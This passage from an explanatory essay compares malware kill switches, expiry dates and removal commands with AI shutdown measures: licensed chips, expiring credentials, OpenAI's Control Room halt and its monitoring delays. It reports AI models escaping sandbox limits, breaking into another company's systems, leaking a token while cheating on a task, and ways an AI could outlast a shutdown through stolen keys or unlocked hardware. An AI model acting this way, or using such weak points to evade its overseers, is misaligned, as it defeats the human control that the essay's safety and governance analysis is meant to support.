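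Duqu's limit was also more thorough than Stuxnet's, because it removed existing copies, while Stuxnet's only prevented new ones. But Duqu was easier to limit. It didn't copy itself, and researchers believed it had affected only six to ten organisations, so its operators could decide for each computer whether to keep the infection.

### How much a program can multiply before it expires

Suppose that the number of copies doubles every *d* days and that *L* days remain before they all expire. They can then multiply by at most

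maximum growth = 2^(*L*/*d*)

With a doubling time of five days, a 30-day permission leaves room for six doublings, or growth by a factor of 64. A one-day permission leaves room for only a fifth of a doubling, which is a factor of about 1.15. The benefit of a short permission depends heavily on how fast the program spreads:

| Time left before expiry | Growth if copies double every 5 days | Growth if copies double every day |
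|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 7 days | 2.6 times | 128 times |
| 30 days | 64 times | about 1.07 billion times |

A fixed expiry date only works if every copy obeys it, no copy can extend it, and new copies inherit it. Stuxnet's 2012 date met the last requirement because every copy had the same date. Its 21-day limit on infecting USB sticks did not, because the 21 days started again on each newly infected computer. A chain of infections could therefore continue until 2012, even though each computer spread the worm for only three weeks.

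The formula gives a ceiling, and real programs run out of computers. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, account for this with the equation used for epidemics:

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable computers already infected, *t* is the time in hours, and *K* is the number of computers that each copy can infect per hour at the start. While *a* is small, the worm grows exponentially. As *a* approaches 1, most of the computers it finds are already infected, and growth stops.

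Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* for Code Red at about 1.8, so the worm initially doubled every 23 minutes. At that rate, it would have grown almost 90-billion-fold in 14 hours if there had been enough computers to infect. A daily permission would have been useless against Code Red, and even an hourly one would have let it grow sixfold.

Stuxnet's creators had to choose *L* once, before they knew how fast the worm would spread, and they chose about three years. A renewable permission avoids this problem. The program can run for years on a series of short permissions, and if something goes wrong, the people in charge stop renewing them. The number of copies can then grow only until the current permission runs out.

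### Chips that need a licence

AI researchers have applied this principle mainly to chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* recounts that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed requiring a valid "operating license" for advanced AI chips to run. An AI system on an unlicensed chip would lose its computing power even if its own code had no off-switch.

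Several proposals develop the idea. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a temporary cryptographic password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the power to refuse renewals as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use on chips they had already allowed companies to install.

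The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie argues that the chips have to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Stuxnet's creators had much the same problem with the computers at Natanz. Petrie would put thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip, and each would work as follows:

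1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

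The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Each block controls something small but necessary, such as part of the chip's addition or data routing, so a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The paper's assessment relies on reasoning through possible attacks, so it can't show how well a manufactured chip would withstand a skilled team with a laboratory.

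Because the allowance counts operations, setting back a clock wouldn't extend it. But an idle chip keeps its allowance even when switched on, so an owner could save some for use after the authority had stopped issuing licences. A licence that expired at a fixed time would prevent this, but it would need a clock that the owner couldn't change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists accurate timekeeping inside the secure device as a requirement for time-based rules.

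The growth formula carries over if every chip that can run the model has the lock. That condition is hard to meet, because chips already sold would keep working without licences, and so would new ones from any manufacturer that left the lock out. According to Axios, the think tank recognised that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge AI chips. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post, proposes a timer on a data centre's power supply. A commenter on the post notes that the timer likewise fails if the AI copies itself to hardware without one, or persuades a person to do it.

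Petrie had earlier proposed a version that would use security features in existing chips. It would be quicker to introduce, but a sophisticated physical attack might need to defeat only one mechanism per chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorisation through a chip's built-in software, but concedes that such measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security". They might still make a large secret cluster too expensive to assemble, even if someone could unlock a few chips.

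### Credentials and alarms

Developers could also put the time limit on an AI agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services. If the credentials expired every hour, the agent would lose access to email, databases and payment systems unless someone renewed them, though the model itself could keep running.

Unlike Stuxnet's fixed expiry date, current AI shutdown products tend to leave the system running until someone intervenes. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials when an operator orders it to. The agent keeps its access until then.

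Axios also describes OpenAI's emergency procedure. If a monitoring system reports that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the danger is real. The procedure still depends on the monitor detecting the problem and on a person carrying out the pause.

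### What happens when a renewal fails

A licence can lapse because the authority refused to renew it or because somebody cut a cable, and the chip can't distinguish between the two. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or deliver new licences another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data centre.

Longer licences make accidents less disruptive but slow down deliberate shutdowns. A three-day licence lets a hospital's AI system keep running through a three-day network failure, but it also lets a dangerous system run for up to three more days after the authority decides to stop it. In that time, the number of copies could grow by about half if it doubles every five days, or eightfold if it doubles every day.

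Restarts are a weak point too. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a storm cut off both a data centre's electricity and its connection to the licensing authority, the chips couldn't resume work when the power came back, no matter how long their last licences were meant to run. In Petrie's example, a million chips with a thousand blocks each, all renewing twice a day, would need two billion licences a day. A fault at the authority could stop many customers at once.

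An attacker might cause such a fault on purpose by destroying every copy of the keys that sign licences, which Petrie says would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places reduces that danger but gives thieves more places to try. Someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, which would break the condition that no copy can renew its own permission. An AI system that obtained them could keep itself running. Petrie's remedies include requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all.

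These protections don't settle whether the people with the keys would use them fairly. A licensing authority could cut off a competitor, a foreign customer or a political opponent by doing nothing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would set the rules for a chip, with options ranging from its owner to a group of states. Requiring agreement among several states would make it harder for one government to abuse the system. But if every renewal needed all of their signatures, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing to sign. Requiring only a majority would avoid this, but it would let the majority act against the other states.

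*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* allows for a chip that slows down when its licence lapses, which would make all these failures less severe. A hospital might be able to keep its most urgent services running at the reduced speed. But a dangerous model could also keep running, so the speed would have to be too low for the model to do whatever made it dangerous.

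### From licences to location checks

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip security, would impose a weaker requirement than a renewable licence. Introduced in May 2025, it would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. They might do this through inspections, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chips themselves.

Even the tracking requirements have met resistance. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, Nvidia's representatives said in private "of course we can do this", though they never put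 it in writing. A licensing system would need much more than a location signal, including new circuits and an authority that almost never went offline.

The bill is one of three on chip security that lawmakers have considered adding to the annual defence bill. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a set of chip restrictions (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his backing as the last approval the measures needed to be included.

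*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Periodic inspections could be enough. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. The quoted requirement is about detecting a smuggled chip, which could keep running after the authorities discovered it.

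## Commands that tell malware to remove itself

A removal command is more flexible than a built-in expiry date, because whoever controls the malware can send it at any time. Nobody could bring Stuxnet's expiry date forward once the worm was released. A removal command needs a working channel, though, so a copy that never contacts its command server won't receive it.

Malware usually starts the connection to its command server, since most firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. It checks for instructions when the computer starts, or at regular intervals, and carries out any that the server sends back. Many malicious programs accept a command to exit, a command to delete themselves, or both. The exit command is weaker because the program stays on the disk and usually runs again when the computer restarts. Malware that gets no reply generally keeps running.

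### Flame's operators clean up

On May 28, 2012, researchers announced the discovery of Flame, an elaborate spying program that stole data from computers in Iran, Israel and other countries. Within days, its operators were sending it commands to remove itself.

Symantec saw the command for Flame to remove itself arrive on honeypots, decoy computers that analysts infect on purpose. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012) points out that an ordinary victim would have noticed nothing. The command server sent a file called browse32.ocx, which held a list of Flame's files and folders. The file deleted everything on the list, then wrote random characters over the disk to hide the traces.

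Flame already had a removal function, named SUICIDE, but its operators sent a new removal module instead. Symantec didn't know why. According to IT World Canada, the operators had created the module's latest version on May 9, almost three weeks before Flame became public, so they had probably prepared for being caught. Sending a new module also let them update the list of files to delete.

The command to remove Flame reached only infected machines that contacted servers the operators still controlled. Security firms had already taken over some of the other servers, according to Modern Ghana, and machines that contacted those stayed infected. The operators wanted to destroy evidence, and removing Flame did not recover the documents stolen from victims.

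### Coreflood: an order to exit, repeated at every restart

Police can use the same channel if they capture it. The US government did this in April 2011 with Coreflood, a botnet that recorded keystrokes and passwords for use in fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department moves to disable malicious software* (2011) reported that Coreflood had probably been operating for almost a decade.

On April 12, agents seized five command servers and many of the domain names that led to them. With a court's permission, they replaced the servers with two substitutes. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the substitute server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

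Coreflood accepted the commands because it didn't check who sent them. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that the program was quite old, and that many newer botnets accept commands only with proof that they come from the real controllers. Police need the operators' keys or working servers to command those botnets, not just control of the address that the malware contacts.

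The order to stop lasted only until the computer restarted. Coreflood then ran again, requested instructions and received another order to stop. The US government therefore had to keep a substitute server online, and in its *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) it asked the court for another 30 days to do so. The US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* records that the court agreed.

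Seizing the servers also stopped Coreflood's operators from changing the program, which they had been doing often enough to stay ahead of antivirus software. Once the changes stopped, antivirus companies could release updates that recognised the latest versions.

The memorandum includes a rough comparison between machines that received the command and machines that didn't. The substitute servers did not answer requests from abroad, because the court order covered only the United States. Between April 13 and April 22, daily contacts from infected machines fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% elsewhere.

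The stop command probably explains little of that difference. A stopped copy still contacted the server at its next restart, so repeating the command wouldn't keep lowering the count. The US government credited the decline to antivirus updates and to owners who cleaned or disconnected their machines. The FBI had also notified more victims in the United States than abroad. The count ended on Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off.

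Nobody knew how many computers Coreflood had infected. Krebs on Security (2011) puts the number at 378,000 by 2008, while CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* estimates 2.3 million for 2011. The FBI was trying to notify the owners of hundreds of thousands of infected computers. It couldn't get an exact count from its own servers because they didn't collect the information needed to tell infected computers apart.

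The clearest evidence that the order helped comes from a hospital network. After the FBI's warning, the network's security chief found Coreflood on about 2,000 of 14,000 computers. The program was no longer running on them, so staff could investigate and repair the damage without first having to stop the computers from leaking data.

The government could also have sent Coreflood a command to uninstall itself. It planned to do this only for identified victims who gave written consent. Those victims might have included some of the 17 or so state and local agencies, 30 colleges and 20 healthcare organisations on the FBI's list. Owners of other infected PCs had to remove the program themselves. By then, according to Krebs on Security, the thieves had taken more than 500 gigabytes of banking credentials and other data, which no command to an infected PC could recover.

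### Emotet: a removal date chosen by police

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a service for delivering other criminals' malware. The US Department of Justice counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 17, 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

That January, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers, as Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced. They then used Emotet's own update system against it:

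1. Police replaced the Emotet file on the servers with one of their own.
2. Infected computers downloaded the police file at their next scheduled update.
3. The new file contacted only servers that police controlled, which locked out the criminals.
4. At 1 p.m. on April 25, by each computer's own clock, the file uninstalled Emotet.

BornCity's *Emotet Malware has been automatically uninstalled on April 25, 2021* describes the last step as deleting Emotet's Windows services and the registry entry that started it. Germany's federal police, the BKA, led this part of the operation. Europol told reporters it wasn't involved, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

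The file police sent to infected computers was set to remove Emotet on a fixed date. Unlike Coreflood's stop command, it needed no connection on that day. If a laptop received the file in February and then went offline, the file would still remove Emotet in April, provided the laptop's clock was right. The three-month wait also gave administrators time to examine infected machines before the evidence disappeared.

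SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers received the police update. This is compatible with the Justice Department's figure of 1.6 million, which covers every machine that appeared infected over more than nine months, because some owners would have cleaned theirs before the update arrived.

The police file removed Emotet but not the other malware that Emotet had already installed. That could include TrickBot and QakBot, which steal banking details and let in further malware, or the ransomware Ryuk. A computer could therefore still be under criminal control after the April deadline.

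In November 2021, ten months after police seized Emotet's servers, researchers saw TrickBot, a program that Emotet used to deliver, installing a new version of Emotet. Police had disabled the old copies, but somebody still had the code and could build new servers for it. A removal command sent through seized servers reaches only the copies that connect to them, and the new copies connected to different servers.

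### Qakbot and PlugX

In August 2023, the FBI used a similar method against Qakbot, malware that had been in use since 2008. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department said the FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Emotet used to install Qakbot, so some of these machines may have been left over from the 2021 clean-up.

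The uninstaller cut each computer off from Qakbot but, like the Emotet file, did not remove other malware. The criminals started again within four months. In December 2023, Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that spread a new version of Qakbot.

PlugX, a spying tool, already contained the command that authorities needed to remove it. The Justice Department attributed the version in this case to hackers working for the Chinese government, who had used it since at least 2014. One variant copied itself to USB sticks, and its operators had apparently abandoned many of the infections. In 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address that these copies still contacted.

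Sekoia found that PlugX would delete itself on command. French authorities began a removal campaign in 2024 and shared the method with other countries. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect owners' files, then sent it to infected computers in the United States between August 2024 and January 3, 2025. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

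The self-delete order cleaned the computer but not the USB sticks that had been plugged into it. Sekoia had also considered sending a program that would clean any stick plugged in at the time, but this was more intrusive because the stick might hold private files. Neither method could reach a stick that was not plugged in or a computer that stayed offline throughout the operation.

| Malware | Sender and order | Approximate age of the malware | Machines | What the order left behind |
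|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | US government: exit | 10 years | Hundreds of thousands, order sent only in the US | The program itself |
| Emotet | Police, led by Germany for the removal: uninstall on a set date | 7 years | About 1 million | Other malware |
| Qakbot | FBI: download an uninstaller | 15 years | More than 700,000 identified | Other malware |
| PlugX | FBI, using a French method: self-delete | At least 10 years | About 4,258 in the US | Copies on USB sticks |

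Many computers had been infected for much less time than the table suggests, but each botnet's operators still had years to steal data before anyone sent the command to remove the malware. The command takes moments to carry out, but finding the servers, getting legal permission and coordinating several countries takes far longer.

### Halting a model on its developer's servers

Shutting down an AI model hosted by its developer is much easier than removing malware, because the developer already owns or rents the servers and doesn't need the program to carry out a command. Malware can go on recording passwords after it loses its command server, but a hosted model can't produce any more text once the developer's chips stop running it.

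The hard part is finding the right job among thousands and stopping it quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system for this. The system connects all the company's research jobs that run a model, including training, tests and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next requests model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has cancelled that permission, the engine refuses the request.

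Because the engine enforces the halt, researchers don't have to build an off-switch into their own programs. A removal command, by contrast, works only if the malware carries it out, and edited copies of WannaCry showed how easily someone can remove the code that makes malware stop. A research job at OpenAI would get no more output even if it ignored every message from Control Room.

The 35-second delay occurs because the system caches permission checks, reusing a recent one for a short time instead of repeating it for every request. A cancelled job can keep running until its stored approval expires. In effect, each job has a licence lasting about half a minute, much shorter than the several days Petrie suggested for chips. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

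Half a minute can still matter when many agents work at once. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That many agents do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds.

Like Duqu, Control Room makes stopping the default. If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until Control Room is working again. Crashing it would therefore not help a model keep running.

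OpenAI can accept this rule because interrupting an experiment wastes money and time but doesn't cut off a hospital. The rule covers all research jobs that use frontier models, the company's most capable, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Its public service is more centralised and already has ways to take a model offline, according to 凤凰网. The 35-second figure applies to the research system, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT from more than a billion users.

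### The alarm that didn't stop the job

A fast switch is useful only if a person or another program triggers it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during a training task and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the job but didn't, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

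The total delay has three parts:

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

Control Room shortens the last part, but the limits for the other two are much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the September incident, states the company's aim of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the job runs for an hour before the 35 seconds begin.

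Automatic halts can stop a job without waiting for a person to decide. Under OpenAI's current rule for research, if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and stops the job by itself. Such a step can fail, as the September job showed, and a person then has to notice the failure. In that case a person was already looking at the alert, and the job still ran for hours.

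Monitoring can only detect problems in the jobs it covers. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses an estimated total of about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The first stage checks the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

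After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It wanted to find the cause and add barriers at two independent layers of the network, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with changes meant to make the model better behaved.

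This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. That pause came after one of its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had also halted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it restart. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work.

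So the company can stop a job in seconds but may need days or weeks before it is ready to restart it. Similarly, in the Coreflood operation, the stop order took effect almost immediately, but finding and cleaning the infected machines took much longer.

### What a central halt leaves behind

Halting inference stops the model from generating new actions, but it doesn't stop ordinary programs the model has already started. Suppose an agent rents a server from another company and starts a script there that it wrote to copy files every hour. If the developer then halts the model, the script keeps copying files because it needs no further output from the model. Someone has to find the server and shut the script down.

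The script could even restart the agent. If it sends the model a new request every morning, the agent will resume work when the developer lifts the halt, unless the developer also blocks the account. Emotet returned in a similar way, through a program it had installed earlier.

Agents can also depend on more than one company. The program that directs an agent often runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model elsewhere. If one developer refuses the requests, the customer can switch the program to a competitor's model and give that model the same notes and passwords. A developer therefore can't stop the whole agent by withdrawing its own model.

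Information that has left the system is harder still to recover. TechSpot describes an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, while trying to cheat on a math task. Stopping the model wouldn't make the token secret again. The company would have to cancel the token and check whether anyone had used it. In another incident, OpenAI's agents copied public information from the US financial regulator to other websites, where it would have stayed even if the agents had been stopped.

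These leftovers become more likely as a model moves from research into use. During research, OpenAI tries to keep its models away from the internet. Before a public release, it lets staff use them for real work, and a model may then have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. A halt would still work at this stage, but engineers would have to check many more places afterwards.

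Control Room's records could help with that search, since the system tracks jobs as well as stopping them. In the Coreflood operation, the FBI similarly sent owners notices identifying the machines that needed attention. But OpenAI can't use Control Room to inspect another company's servers, so it would have to warn the owners and rely on them to look.

The halt would not work on stolen weights, because a thief would run the model on other chips with an inference engine that doesn't require OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the inability to reliably shut down a model in its definition of "loss of control", but it covers theft separately, under security. OpenAI protects unreleased weights through encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, such as requiring several people to approve access. These measures have to work before a thief gets a copy.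 A developer also can't use the halt to stop others from running weights it has published.

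## NotPetya: a worm with no recall

NotPetya appeared on June 27, 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, and made the computers it reached unusable. Police could remove Emotet because its copies kept contacting a server for updates, but NotPetya's copies had no such contact, so nobody could recall the worm, including the people who released it.

### An update to a tax program

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a program Ukrainian companies use for accounting and filing taxes. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses had it, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, a report by the Cisco Talos security team that examined the servers of M.E.Doc's maker. The attackers had broken into those servers and hidden a backdoor, a concealed way to control a computer, in three of the program's updates between April and June.

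The backdoor received commands through M.E.Doc's own update server, so its traffic looked like routine update checks. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found that it also collected the identification number that each organisation doing business in Ukraine has, so the attackers could tell which company an infected computer belonged to.

On June 27, the attackers redirected M.E.Doc's update traffic to a server they controlled in France, which sent the worm to computers that had the backdoor. The redirection lasted from 9:12 to 12:31 UTC. The attackers then restored the original settings, and Cisco Talos saw no new organisations infected outside those hours. Restoring the settings stopped delivery but had no effect on copies already delivered.

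Inside a network, the worm stole passwords from the infected computer and used them to log in to others through standard Windows administration tools. It also used EternalBlue, the attack WannaCry had used, and a similar one called EternalRomance. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cyber security agency, describes the stolen passwords as the most effective method in most cases. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaws in March, but a patched computer still accepts an administrator's password, so the worm could spread from one unpatched machine to patched ones across the network.

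The worm reached Heritage Valley Health System, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, just over two hours after the first deliveries in Ukraine. It arrived through a connection to another organisation's infected network, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers. Staff lost access to patient histories and laboratory records. The systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology were down for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

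### What was missing

NotPetya had no web check like WannaCry's, so a researcher couldn't stop it by registering a domain. It had no expiry date either, although its developers knew how to build a timer. In December 2016, the same Russian unit had attacked Ukraine's finance ministry with KillDisk, a program that let its operator set the date and time it would start destroying files. The US Department of Justice alleges that one officer, Pavel Frolov, worked on both NotPetya and KillDisk.

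Each copy of NotPetya had only a short time to spread. It scheduled a restart of the computer, and the worm didn't run again afterwards. Analysts reported delays ranging from ten minutes to two hours. But the restart was also part of the attack. Where the worm had administrator rights, the restarted computer showed a fake disk-check message while the malware encrypted the disk. By the time of the restart, a copy might have infected many other machines.

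The attackers could run any command through the M.E.Doc backdoor, so in principle they could have sent a clean-up program to the computers where they had first planted the worm. But the backdoor was part of M.E.Doc and didn't spread with the worm. Copies that had moved to computers without M.E.Doc couldn't receive commands.

The attackers could not undo the damage either. NotPetya demanded $300 in Bitcoin and displayed a code for victims to send with proof of payment. In working ransomware, a code like this lets the criminals find the right decryption key. CERT-EU's *Petya-Like Malware Campaign* (2017) reported that NotPetya generated the code at random, with no connection to the key, and that it also erased part of the disk. The email provider soon blocked the attackers' contact address. Some victims had paid within hours, before anyone worked out that the attackers could not recover their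 data.

Nobody could stop the worm itself, so companies cut the connections it was using. Microsoft's security chief, Bret Arsenault, learned early that morning that a supplier's device in Ukraine was infected. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* quotes him as saying the company had "seconds to make the decision". Microsoft disconnected the whole country from its network, even though an interruption could have disrupted the work of closing its accounts for the financial year, which was then under way.

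### A vaccine for one machine at a time

Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, examined NotPetya while visiting his parents in Israel. He had only a MacBook, which couldn't run the worm, so he read through its code. As he recounted on the podcast Malicious Life, he looked for places where the program quit and found one near the beginning. NotPetya checked the Windows folder for a file with a particular name and exited if it was there.

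NotPetya took the name from its own program file, not from its code, and someone had since given Serper's sample a random name. After about an hour of asking around online, he learned from another researcher that the original was called "perfc". He posted instructions to create a file with that name. Some people told him the trick worked and others accused him of lying. It took about two hours for enough people to confirm that it worked.

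The disagreement may have had a technical cause. Positive Technologies (2017) found that NotPetya looked for the vaccine file only if it had administrator rights. Without them, it encrypted the user's files even if the vaccine file was present, though the computer could still start. *Malicious Life* describes the vaccine as 100% effective, which overstates its protection.

Cybereason (2017) announced that its researcher Serper had discovered a "killswitch". Serper had been more careful on Twitter, calling it "a temporary workaround" and not a general switch like the one Marcus Hutchins had found in WannaCry. Hutchins agreed, and SC Media quotes him dismissing the companies' claims as "nothing more than PR" because a real kill switch would have to work remotely.

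Hutchins registered one address, and new copies of WannaCry around the world began to quit without their victims doing anything. Serper's file, by contrast, protected only the computer it was on, and only if somebody put it there before the worm arrived. An administrator could copy it to thousands of machines at once, but that would not stop a computer already spreading NotPetya. CERT-EU also noted that an attacker could defeat this protection by renaming the worm's program file.

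The vaccine also came late. Serper remembers publishing it at about 8 p.m. Israeli time (5 p.m. UTC), four and a half hours after the attackers stopped delivering the worm. By the next day, CERT-EU knew of no new cases. The vaccine was probably most useful to organisations still fighting the worm inside their networks.

Serper first assumed that the check was meant to keep NotPetya from attacking the same computer twice. Positive Technologies concluded the same, because the worm created the file itself if it was missing. Serper later read in *Sandworm*, Andy Greenberg's book about the attackers, that investigators had found the file on computers the attackers apparently wanted to spare so they could keep using them. Both explanations could be true, since anyone who knows the file's name can also use a check against double infection to protect a computer. If the book is right, the attackers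 could protect chosen machines, but they too had to choose them in advance.

### The spread and the cost

Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine on the first day, followed by infections in 64 other countries. Microsoft later put the total at under 20,000 machines, more than 70% of them in Ukraine. ESET found a similar share, 75%, in detections among its own customers, according to Fortune's *Police suggest Petya ransomware attack was a distraction* (2017).

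Security companies see only the computers that report to them, so these totals are too low, and the ranking of countries depends on where each company sells its software. UNIAN's *Petya.A ransomware map* gives ESET's full list, with Germany second at 9% and Russia below 1%, but the head of Germany's cyber security agency thought Russia had suffered the most after Ukraine. Still, the two companies have different customers, so their agreement on Ukraine makes a share of roughly three-quarters fairly believable.

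The share of infections is a poor guide to who lost the most money. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET for the figure that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but ESET's published breakdown counted infections, not damage. Many of the largest known losses were elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, FedEx spent about $400 million on its Dutch subsidiary TNT Express, and a large American drug company spent more than $500 million, for a total of at least $1.2 billion. Ukraine's cyber police counted over 2,000 affected companies in the country, most of which never published their losses.

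The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, traces this figure to the White House and notes that it became the standard partly because popular media used it. The White House's official statement in February 2018 mentioned only "billions of dollars", and a British minister spoke of hundreds of millions. RAND estimated $3 billion to $57 billion, a range Johansmeyer excludes as too wide to be useful. One of the remaining estimates, $8 billion, comes from an offhand remark Johansmeyer made at an insurance workshop.

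Johansmeyer keeps the $10 billion estimate because the US government is the most credible source available. The figure is reasonable as a rough guide, but it is not a measurement. The same dataset puts WannaCry at $4 billion, although it infected far more computers. If both estimates are roughly right, much of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly NotPetya destroyed the networks of a few very large companies.

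### Whether the attackers expected it to leave Ukraine

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on the same day in February 2018. The British Foreign Ministry, quoted by DW, said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors and that the worm spread further because of its "indiscriminate design". The White House called the attack "reckless" and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Neither government claimed that Russia had set out to attack the rest of the world.

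The 2020 indictment goes somewhat further, alleging that the officers designed NotPetya to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims, that their unit acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties", and that several of them celebrated afterwards, on or about the day of the attack. No court has tested these allegations at trial. The alleged celebration doesn't show whether the officers were pleased about the damage to Maersk or only about the damage to Ukraine.

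Craig Williams of Cisco was sure that the foreign damage was intended. In a remark quoted on *Malicious Life*, he called the idea of an accident "wishful thinking" and described the worm as a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine. Serper thinks the worm got out of hand. The podcast's host argues that the M.E.Doc backdoor would have been enough to attack Ukraine, so the attackers must have added the worm to reach other countries. But the backdoor gave them access only to computers that ran M.E.Doc. To disable the rest of a Ukrainian bank or power company, they needed malware that could spread, and it would also spread to any foreign office connected to that company.

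NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, which suggests that the attackers had not planned where it would spread. They had chosen its starting point carefully and even collected the identification numbers of possible victims, but the worm did not use those numbers to limit its spread. They probably understood that it would cross borders and accepted this, but it is much less clear whether they wanted it to. Even if they had come to regret releasing it, they had no way to stop it.

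### Publishing model weights

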